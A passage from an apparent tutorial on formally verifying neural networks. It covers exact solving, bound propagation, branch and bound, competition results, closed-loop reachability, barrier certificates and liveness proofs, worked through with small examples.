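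Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, made exact solving practical for ACAS Xu. It extends the simplex method for solving linear programs. Reluplex treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and lets their values be temporarily inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one by one, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. The ten properties come from the 2017 work. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

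### Bounding the output

Bound propagation takes much less computation. It replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If every output in this larger set satisfies the property, the network does too.

The crudest version passes intervals through the network. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does as well. The other sum lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Subtracting the largest h₂ from the smallest h₁ gives −1, and subtracting the smallest h₂ from the largest h₁ gives 2, so y lies in [−1, 2]. This bound is correct but too loose to prove or disprove that y ≥ −0.5.

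The bound is loose because the intervals don't capture how the two units depend on the same inputs. The smallest h₁ occurs only at (0, 0), where h₂ is 0, and the largest h₂ occurs only at (1, 0), where h₁ is 1. The bound of −1 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, but no input produces both.

Linear bound propagation keeps more of this dependence by carrying formulas instead of plain numbers. For a unit whose sum z may have either sign, between l and u, it draws a straight line above the ReLU's bent graph:

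h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h₂ this gives h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The first unit is always on in this region, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. Together they give

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5,

and the right-hand side is never below −0.5. That just proves the property. It would not prove y ≥ −0.25, although this is also true.

The line below the graph can have any slope α between 0 and 1, giving the bound h ≥ αz, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts these slopes with gradient methods to tighten the final bound.

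### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, the obvious split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is also at least 0.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so y ≥ 0 everywhere and the property holds. The second case works only because the verifier combines the formulas before it bounds them. Plain interval arithmetic would bound h₁ between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, which gives the same lower bound of −1 on y as before.

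*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. The verifier computes p̂, a lower bound on the margin by which the output satisfies the property.

1. Put the original problem in a queue.
2. Take a problem from the queue and compute p̂.
3. If p̂ is positive, this problem is proved and needs no further work.
4. Otherwise, choose a ReLU unit whose sign is still open. Add two problems to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off.
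5. If the queue becomes empty, the property holds. If every sign is fixed and p̂ is still negative, it fails.

The final step can compute an exact bound because the network is linear once every sign is fixed. In the example, the margin is y + 0.5. Intervals give p̂ = −0.5 for the original problem, and after the split both parts have p̂ = 0.5.

A badly chosen unit doubles the work without tightening the bound. Ren and colleagues recorded search trees of 163 to 2,535 problems on five image networks. Since p̂ nearly always improved from one split to the next, they tried splitting several units at once and going back only if they had split too many. This cut average running time by 17% to 30%. α,β-CROWN gains speed by bounding many parts in parallel on a graphics processor.

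A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the example's square at x₁ = 0.5, plain interval bounds prove y ≥ −0.5 in both halves. Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs. Cutting every input once for an image with 3,072 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so for images the better tools split on units.

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, and MathWorks's program splits their ranges into boxes. For each box, it finds the network's choice at the centre and tries to prove that the network makes the same choice throughout the box. If the proof fails, it looks for a counterexample with a quick gradient-based attack, and if it finds none, it halves the box. Property 3 holds for 42 of the 45 networks and fails for the other three.

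Those three failures may not be faults in the networks. They occur where the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ has one of its three highest values. The intruder is straight ahead on the map but far above or below, so clear of conflict could be the right advice. Property 3 has no condition on τ, so it doesn't exclude these cases. MathWorks notes that the 2017 study checked properties 1 to 4 on only some of the networks. The same researchers later extended the properties to all 45, and the competition does the same. When a counterexample like this appears, someone who knows the application has to decide whether to fix the network or narrow the precondition.

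### Why some checks take so long

No known method is fast on every ReLU network, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check, and a fast general method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

A linear program can check a suspected violation in polynomial time, given which of the network's units are on and which are off. Finding a violation is NP-hard, which can be shown by reducing a known NP-complete problem to it. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

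One way to build the network uses 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "a or not b or c", the unit max(0, b − a − c) outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Subtracting one such unit per clause from 1 gives an output y₁ that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. A second output y₂ therefore sums x − max(0, 2x − 1) over all the variables. Each term is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and positive in between.

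The network has an input that gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that always found such inputs quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which very few complexity theorists think is possible. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem, so it is co-NP-complete, as stated in the previous section.

This is a statement about the worst case. The competition includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved them all. How hard a check is also depends on how the network is written down. Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes the proof harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which more units can be either on or off.

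### What the competitions found

VNN-COMP runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and related instances form a benchmark. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. A tool that guesses therefore gains points only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The organisers then rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100.

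The regular track contains the benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted to include:

| Regular track | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Instances | 2,699 | 3,373 |
| Tools in the ranking | 7 | 13 |
| First place (score) | α,β-CROWN (1,566.9) | α,β-CROWN (2,344.0) |
| Second place | NeuralSAT (1,430.2) | Vibecheck (2,278.6) |
| Third place | PyRAT (1,228.4) | PyRAT (1,813.6) |
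| Instances solved by the winner | 2,575 (95.4%) | 3,164 (93.8%) |

The regular track added several harder benchmarks in 2026, so the lower share that year doesn't mean that verifiers got worse. An easy benchmark, safeNLP, also raised the shares a lot in both years. Its networks have about 4,000 weights, and the winner solved all 1,080 of its instances each year. Without those instances, the winner's share in 2025 would have been about 92%.

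ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and refuting 47. Most of the refutations concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" not get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. MathWorks found violations of this property on 39 networks.

Including the extended track, the 2025 networks ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million. Size was a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved all 18 instances for the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, but some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. It solved 64.5% of the instances in 2025 and 80% in 2026 on networks for the CIFAR-100 image set, which have 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Those instances allow every pixel to change, and the designers had removed the ones that a basic bounding method could prove.

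A newer benchmark gives a better idea of the current limit. It uses image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to certify. The benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks for up to 1,000 seconds each, and about 5% still timed out. On the worst network, 14% did. These networks are all far smaller than today's large language models.

Violations are usually easier to find than proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in the 2026 competition, runs a standard gradient attack and then tries to bound the output without splitting. It found 1,007 violations to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Someone with a new network can therefore learn a lot by running an attack tool for an hour before setting up a full verifier.

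Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. Vibecheck solved 3,108 instances, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it, though they recorded some for several established tools.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers every input in the stated region and nothing outside it. If a network satisfies property 3, it will not advise clear of conflict to an aircraft 1,800 feet from a fast head-on intruder, but the proof does not cover the same encounter at 1,801 feet.

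The region is also small. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the input space, calculated by multiplying the fractions of the five input ranges it includes. The region still matters because it contains head-on approaches. But at the speeds in the precondition, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, so a correct advisory at that point is of little use if the network has been giving bad advice until then. Checking whether a whole sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart requires analyzing the network in its control loop, using the methods in the next section.

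The postcondition has limits too. Property 3 rules out one advisory and allows the other four, including a turn the wrong way.

Sometimes the region covered by a proof contains numbers computed from the user's input instead of the input itself. SafeNLP concerns sentences, such as a user asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the list. For each original sentence, the designers generated many rewordings and drew the smallest box containing their lists. A proof covers every point in the box, but another user's rewording may fall outside it, and the proof does not cover the language model.

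### How a check goes wrong

A precondition that no input satisfies makes a proof meaningless. Suppose someone swaps two limits in the file for property 3, so that it requires ρ ≤ 1,500 and ρ ≥ 1,800. No input satisfies both, so no counterexample exists and the verifier correctly returns "unsat", as it would for any postcondition. An unusually fast proof is a warning sign of this mistake. An engineer can check for it by deleting the assertions about the outputs and running the file again. The verifier should then return "sat" with an example input to inspect.

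Looking at the example also reveals errors of scale. The ACAS Xu files use rescaled inputs, so a speed of 980 feet per second becomes 0.3. A file that gave the limit as 980 would describe a region far from any input the network will receive, so a proof about it would be valid but useless.

A precondition can also be correct but too narrow to be useful. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves. The movements include shifts of 0.01 mm and turns of 0.00025 degrees. The best tools solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances in 2026, but a working robot's camera makes much larger movements. Engineers can check for this problem using logs from the real system. If few of the recorded inputs satisfy the precondition, the proof covers little of the system's behaviour.

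#### Rounding

Most verifiers do not account for rounding in the deployed network, which can make a result depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

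In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two rankings, a strict one and a tolerant one that accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. The two could differ greatly. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances must have received both verdicts. The strict ranking penalised neither tool and put NNV first on that benchmark, while the tolerant ranking penalised NNV for 19 wrong proofs and put it last.

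A tolerance loosens the constraints, so a property can be true as written but false in its loosened form. A proof and a counterexample can then both be right. For 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. If a counterexample's output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. The organisers also specified one version of the software that replays the counterexamples. This makes the verdicts repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases still depend on the software chosen.

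A counterexample that disappears on replay is a sign of rounding problems, as is a proof with almost no margin. The linear bound in the small example was exactly −0.5, and with less convenient weights a rounding error could have pushed it to either side. The simplest remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property than required, with a margin larger than any rounding error the deployed network could make. Some tools also account for rounding in their own calculations. PyRAT's developers say its bounds remain sound in floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors.

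#### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their proofs are false. Users can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for "unsat", the result that no counterexample exists. In the competition, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances of a benchmark of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better on these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because its designers had filtered out nearly all the instances with known counterexamples.

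Planted counterexamples offer a better test. SoundnessBench uses networks trained to contain violations that ordinary attacks miss. In 2025 all 50 of its instances contained a counterexample, so every reported proof was false. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA 18, and both received points for these under the strict scoring. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. In 2026 it too received a penalty, for one of the 60 instances. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas serve the same purpose, since their designers know in advance which formulas have solutions.

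Wrong verdicts have different causes. SobolBox estimates the range of the output from samples, a method its developer calls unsound. Under the tolerant scoring, 403 of its verdicts on safeNLP in 2025 were wrong. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties in 2026, which its developer attributed to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file.

Users can partly check a verifier themselves by running random inputs through the network and comparing every unit's value with the bounds the verifier computed for it, which takes little compute. In the small example, if a verifier claimed that h₂ never exceeds 0.9, the input (1, 0) would show that this bound is wrong. ACT includes a check of this kind. Running a second verifier that shares no code with the first also helps, because the two are less likely to have the same bug.

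The most thorough remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. For the small example, it would list the two cases, x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂, with the formulas x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂. The checker would confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that neither formula drops below −0.5. This check would not depend on how the verifier chose the split or computed its bounds, so a bug in those parts could not make a false proof pass. The certificate for a large search has to cover every branch, so it can become very long.

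VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, although the organisers named them as a long-term goal in both years. Certificates would not catch every mistake described here, because they show only that the verifier solved the problem in the file. A file with an empty precondition still has a valid certificate.

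## Proving safety when the network steers a system

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres from a stationary lorry, and its controller brakes as hard as it can. The controller may keep giving the right output until the crash, because a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop. The controller made its mistake earlier, when it let the car keep its speed farther from the lorry. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show that looking one step ahead is not enough, because a state can be harmless in itself and still leave no action that avoids a later collision.

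To prove that every run is safe, a verifier needs three things besides the network: a model of the controlled system, a set of starting states and a set of forbidden states. The model is a function f that gives the next state from the present state and the controller's output u. The specification then reads:

for every run with x(0) in the starting set and x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t))), no x(t) is in the forbidden set.

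A very small system is enough to show how the proofs work. A robot drives along a corridor, and x is its distance in metres from the centre line, negative on the left and positive on the right. At each step a learned controller corrects half of the error:

x' = x + u(x), with u(x) = −0.5x.

The robot starts with |x| ≤ 1 and must keep |x| ≤ 1.2. A ReLU network with two units can compute the controller u(x) = −0.5x exactly, as 0.5 max(0, −x) − 0.5 max(0, x).

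### Computing the reachable states

Reachability analysis follows all the runs at once, by moving a set of states forward instead of a single state.

1. Let R₀ be the set of starting states.
2. Bound the controller's outputs over the current set Rₖ.
3. Put the states and outputs through the model to get a set Rₖ₊₁ that contains every possible next state.
4. If Rₖ₊₁ overlaps the forbidden set, stop without a proof. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until the horizon, the last step that the proof has to cover.

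As with bounds on a single network, the sets usually contain states that no run can reach. A proof up to the horizon is still valid, but an overlap with the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

The corridor robot shows how a false alarm arises. At the start x lies between −1 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and gives x' a range of −1.5 to 1.5, which breaks the limit of 1.2. But x' can reach 1.5 only if x is 1 and u is 0.5, and the controller never steers right when the robot is on the right. The error grows with every step. After ten steps the interval extends to about 58 metres on either side, although the real robot is then within a millimetre of the centre line.

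The false alarm disappears if the verifier tracks how u depends on x. Since x' = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier can derive these bounds from the ReLU network by linear bound propagation, described in the previous section. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) is at least x and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two inequalities give u ≤ 0.25 − 0.75x, so x' ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x ≤ 0.5. The lower bound follows similarly.

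Splitting the set in half also works. If x lies between 0 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0, and plain interval arithmetic bounds x' between −0.5 and 1. The left half gives the mirrored bounds, −1 and 0.5, so both halves stay within the limit.

Practical tools have to do this for curved motion in many dimensions. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) represents each set by a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error. Its tool, DiffReach, alternates between bounding the network's output and moving the physical state forward while that output stays constant. It also bounds the states between controller updates, since the check could otherwise miss a robot passing through a thin obstacle between samples. Some earlier tools turned the Taylor model into intervals before bounding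 the network, which discards the dependence, as in the corridor example.

DiffReach bounded 100 steps of a swarm of six linked quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in about 0.2 seconds. In the position variables, its sets were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. Long horizons remain difficult. In a test on a single quadrotor with a neural controller, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large sets, and splitting the starting set reduced this to 24%. When simulated runs all behave well, infinitely large sets usually mean the bounds are too loose. The tool then has to report "unknown", and the user can try splitting, a tighter kind of set or a smaller starting set.

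### Invariants and barrier certificates

A reachability proof for 5 seconds doesn't cover the sixth. An inductive invariant covers all time, by the invariance argument introduced earlier. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in the set.
2. No forbidden state is in the set.
3. From every state in the set, the next state is also in the set.

A run that starts in such a set never leaves it, so it never reaches a forbidden state. For the corridor robot, the set |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant because it is the starting set, it contains no state beyond 1.2, and the next state, 0.5x, is at most 0.5 from the centre. The third condition concerns a single step, so a verifier can check it without following any run.

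The requirement itself often fails the third condition. For the braking car, "the distance is more than zero" is not an invariant, because a fast car near the lorry satisfies it now and violates it a moment later. An invariant must exclude the states from which it is too late to stop. If v is the speed, "the distance is at least 1 + v²/16 metres" works, provided the controller reacts instantly and brakes fully at the edge of this set. The stopping distance v²/16 then shrinks as fast as the distance to the lorry.

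An invariant also supplies the requirement on single outputs that was missing at the start of this section. In the corridor, |x| ≤ 1 is an invariant exactly when

−1 − x ≤ u(x) ≤ 1 − x for every x between −1 and 1.

This is an ordinary precondition and postcondition for the network alone. Any network that satisfies it keeps the robot safe forever, however the network was trained. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on automatic drug dosing, describes how an earlier method, VerSAILLE, does this for aircraft collision avoidance. VerSAILLE takes a range of control actions that a theorem prover has shown to be safe and turns it into a specification for the network. A network verifier then checks whether the network satisfies that specification.

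#### Certificates as functions

A barrier certificate describes an invariant set by a function h, with h ≥ 0 inside the set and h < 0 outside. For the corridor, h(x) = 1 − |x| works. Some papers reverse the signs. When engineers can't write down a suitable function, they often train a second network to serve as h, and then have to check that it meets the three conditions.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, carry out this check for systems that move in continuous time. A run can leave the set only by crossing the boundary, where h = 0. They list the network's linear pieces that the boundary passes through and check that the motion does not point outward on any of them. They proved 17 of 24 trained certificates valid and refuted the other seven. The time rose steeply with the number of variables, from about 4 seconds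 for the smallest certificate of a two-variable system to more than 8 hours for one of a six-variable system. Refuting a certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe, since another function might still prove it safe.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) states that a system that moves in discrete steps is safe if and only if it has an inductive barrier certificate. The argument above shows that a system with a certificate is safe. To show that every safe system has a certificate, take the set of all states that any run can reach. This set contains the starting states, no step leaves it, and it contains no forbidden state because the system is safe. However, the set may have no description simple enough to find or check.

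Alavi and colleagues make the search easier for systems whose motion preserves order, meaning that a higher state and input never lead to a lower next state. Traffic density on a road behaves roughly like this. They also assume that any state above a forbidden state is forbidden too. The certificate can then be monotone as well, so a whole box of states can be checked at its highest corner. If the step from that corner stays inside the invariant, so does the step from every other point in the box. They certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes, with 13,666 calls to a simulator. Two methods that did not use the order failed on the same network. The user has to know that the system is monotone, because the method does not check this.

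Reachability analysis can also find an invariant by itself. In the corridor, R₁ is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which lies inside R₀, so one step of reachability proves safety for all time. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, found an invariant for a simulated vehicle this way. The set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so the vehicle stays in the step-22 set from then on. That set is about 5.5 units long and the goal region inside it is 1 unit long, so the proof does not show that the vehicle stays at the goal.

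### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools, has a category for systems with neural-network controllers. In 2026 the organisers ran the four participating tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). In one benchmark, on cruise control, the car ahead suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the controlled car must stay at least 10 metres behind it, plus the distance the controlled car travels in 1.4 seconds. The starting set covers gaps of 79 to 100 metres and speeds of 30 to 30.2 metres per second.

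The table gives the fastest verdict on each of the 12 benchmarks. It leaves out immrax, which assumes the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, and whose reported results contradict each other on one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Requirement | Deadline? | Best result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | No | Proved | 0.5 s |
| TORA (cart with a swinging weight), first controller | Stay within bounds for 20 s | No | Proved | 2.9 s |
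| TORA, two other controllers | Reach a target within 5 s | Yes | Both proved | 0.1 s each |
| Unicycle | Reach a target within 10 s | Yes | Proved | 7.1 s |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft) | Avoid a near-collision for 10 steps | No | Varies with descent rate and pilot | Under 0.4 s |
| Single pendulum | Be within an angle range from 0.5 s to 1 s | Yes | Proved | 0.6 s |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | Keep angles and speeds within bounds | No | One proved, one refuted | 67 s; 0.4 s |
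| Airplane | Stay within bounds for 2 s | No | Refuted | 1.9 s |
| Attitude control | Avoid a forbidden set for 3 s | No | Proved | 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Settle in a height range within 5 s | Yes | Proved | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | No | Undecided | – |
| Navigation, two controllers | Avoid an obstacle and be at the goal at 6 s | Yes | Both proved | 135 s; 2.3 s |
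| CartPole | Be balanced from 8 s to 10 s | Yes | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 s |

Half of the benchmarks include a deadline. Since deadlines are safety properties, the tools check them with the same reachable sets. Proving that a system reaches a goal requires the whole set to lie inside the target, because an overlap shows only that some runs might arrive. The corridor robot is within 0.125 metres of the centre line after three steps and within 0.0625 after four, so it meets the requirement "come within 0.1 metres in four steps", but from x = 1 it misses a three-step deadline. In *Verification in the Loop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) rewarded a controller during training for any overlap with the goal, so they had to search afterwards for the starting states from which arrival was certain.

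A reported proof may cover less than the benchmark requires. JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor from the required starting set, in which six variables range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded when they ranged from −0.004 to 0.004, a set with a trillionth of the volume. CORA's proof for CartPole covers about 2.6% of the required volume.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure on the spacecraft docking benchmark to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. The benchmark also leaves very little margin for loose bounds. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the highest permitted starting speed is 0.396 and the speed limit is 0.403.

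None of these networks has more than a thousand neurons, whereas verifiers can handle some networks with millions of weights in isolation. In a closed loop, any looseness in the bounds from one step carries into the starting set for the next, so even a small network can be hard to verify over a hundred steps. The 2026 verdicts were essentially the same as those of 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

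### Training controllers that are easier to verify

The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size that do the same job. Engineers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses single states, and the second with whole sets of possible states. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends partly on how it was trained.

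Wang and colleagues put the verifier inside the training loop in 2021. They changed the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, computed the reachable sets for each version, and moved the parameters towards the better one. Chaudhury and colleagues compute the gradient of the bounds directly, which cut training on one example from 188 to 45 seconds. They also penalise the volume of the bounds. Two controllers trained with a strong and a weak penalty behaved almost identically, but the same fast verifier produced much tighter bounds for the one trained with the strong penalty. The penalty doesn't guarantee safety, so the finished controller still needs a proof.

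Training can produce the certificate together with the controller. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) do this for certificates that bound the effect of disturbances in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They train on counterexamples and then verify the result with α,β-CROWN. The certified regions were up to 78 times as large as the region from a matrix-inequality method they derived for comparison.

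Kresse and colleagues repair a finished controller instead of retraining it. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each. When a reachable set includes a forbidden state, their program ReachECO looks for a better action in the last cell before that state. If no action there can help, it goes back one step at a time until it finds a cell where a different action would avoid the forbidden state. A solver then chooses actions that satisfy all these repairs together.

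ReachECO repaired five cruise-control networks in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for all time. A comparison method trained ordinary ReLU controllers for the same task for another 200,000 steps but never removed every collision in tests. In another task, a simulated car had no unsafe runs in 1,000 trials, yet reachability analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the action in 39 cells and then obtained a safety proof. Kresse and colleagues can't say whether the original violation was real, because loose bounds could also have caused it. The 1,000 trials could have missed a real but rare violation.

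### When the model is wrong

All these proofs concern the model f, and the real machine may behave differently because tyres wear, sensors drift and motors respond late. This is the main objection to closed-loop proofs, and ARCH-COMP shows how much a modelling choice can matter. In VerticalCAS, a network advises a pilot, who then chooses how sharply to respond. If the aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the tools prove safety for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration and refute it for one who always picks the worst. The pendulum controller meets its requirement if it updates every 0.05 seconds, but not in immrax's model, where the controller reacts continuously.

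The usual reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. Let an unknown disturbance w push the corridor robot at every step:

x' = 0.5x + w, with |w| at most some bound W.

The set |x| ≤ 1 remains invariant for W up to 0.5. The larger set |x| ≤ 1.2 remains invariant up to W = 0.6, because 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.2. So if a proof fails once the disturbance is included, one with a different invariant may still succeed. Above 0.6 the requirement itself fails, because repeated pushes in one direction eventually carry the robot past 1.2.

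Sensor errors can be handled the same way. If the controller receives x + e instead of x, then w = −0.5e, so the robot can tolerate readings that are wrong by up to 1.2 metres. With a worse sensor, the robot could be at 1 while the controller reads −1 and steers right, which puts the robot at 1.5. The interval bound was therefore a false alarm only under the assumption of accurate sensing.

Someone still has to choose the disturbance bound. The unicycle benchmark allows an error of only 0.0001 in the acceleration, which a real vehicle could easily exceed. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fit the bounds to measurements, using a linear program to find small uncertainty sets with which an existing model covers every recorded run. They also bound the probability that a new run falls outside the model, assuming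 that new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

What a model must match depends on the property:

- Reachset conformance requires that, at each time step, every output the real system can produce lies in the model's reachable set. This is enough to carry over a proof that the output never enters a forbidden region.
- Trace conformance requires the model to be able to produce every whole sequence of outputs that the real system can produce.
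- Simulation conformance requires the model to match the sequences of internal states as well.

Suppose a real pendulum can swing from left to right, but its model can start on either side and always stays there. At each step, the pendulum and the model can each be on either side, so the model is reachset-conformant. But a proof that the model never changes sides doesn't apply to the pendulum. For such a proof to carry over, the model must be trace-conformant.

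Other researchers accept a small probability of failure to get a guarantee that covers a larger region. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) test a controller on randomly drawn starting states and disturbances. If each run had more than a 1% chance of a violation, 459 independent runs would have less than a 1% chance of finishing without one. A tester who sees no violations in 459 runs can therefore be 99% confident that the chance per run is at most 1%. The regions that passed such tests were about 6 times as large as the mathematically certified region for a pole balanced on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor.

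The statistical guarantee applies only to the simulator and the chosen distribution of disturbances, so Curcio and colleagues also tested their controllers on physical machines. The controllers outperformed the others tested, both in normal conditions and under strong disturbances. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses a function to bound the gap between the simulator and the real system for each state and control input, at a stated confidence.

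Hardware trials can reveal errors that the model left out, but researchers usually run only a few trials. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot with a verified shield, a filter that overrides unsafe actions. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield on, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. But a robot that collided in 15% of episodes would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 18 without a collision. The shield's guarantee also depends on the robot's distance sensors staying calibrated.

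## Proving that something good eventually happens

A controller that does nothing (u = 0) would meet the corridor robot's safety requirement of staying within 1 metre of the centre line, but the robot would never get closer to the line. If the robot is supposed to reach the centre line, the specification also needs a liveness requirement, for example that every run eventually reaches the target |x| ≤ 0.1.

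A trained controller can stay safe but fail to reach its goal, or reach its goal unsafely. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained networks of several sizes to dock a spacecraft without breaking a speed limit, and simulated each one 4,000 times. The smallest network, with two layers of four units, was safe in every trial but docked in only 10% of them. A network with two layers of 16 units always docked but was safe in only 30% of the trials. Each trial lasted at most 2,000 steps, so the small network's failures don't prove that it would never have docked.

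A liveness guarantee applies to the whole control loop, because a network's output alone doesn't get the robot to its goal. It also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. If someone may stand in the corridor forever, no controller can guarantee that the robot gets past. The specification might therefore say that if the corridor is eventually clear for good, the robot eventually arrives. That assumption is itself a liveness property, which makes the combination awkward to test. If the robot hasn't arrived after an hour, we can't tell from the log that either the assumption or the guarantee is false. Even a proved guarantee sets no limit on how long the robot takes to arrive unless it includes a step bound.

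### A quantity that keeps falling

The falling quantity in a liveness proof is the value of a ranking function V, which assigns a number to each state. In the earlier corridor example, V is the number of cells still to go. V must have a lower bound, and every step outside the target must reduce it by at least some fixed positive amount ε. Without this minimum decrease, V could fall forever without the system reaching the target, just as the sequence 1.5, 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on falls at every step but never gets below 0.5.

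For the robot with u(x) = −0.5x, the function V(x) = |x| works. Outside the target, |x| is more than 0.1 and each step halves it, so V falls by at least 0.05 per step. V starts at 1 or less and has to fall by at most 0.9, so the robot arrives within 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps. The previous section showed that it takes at most four. The certified bound is higher because the proof uses the smallest decrease, which occurs just outside the target, for every step. A proof that V at least halves at every step would give a bound of four steps.

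The condition on V also becomes a requirement on the network alone:

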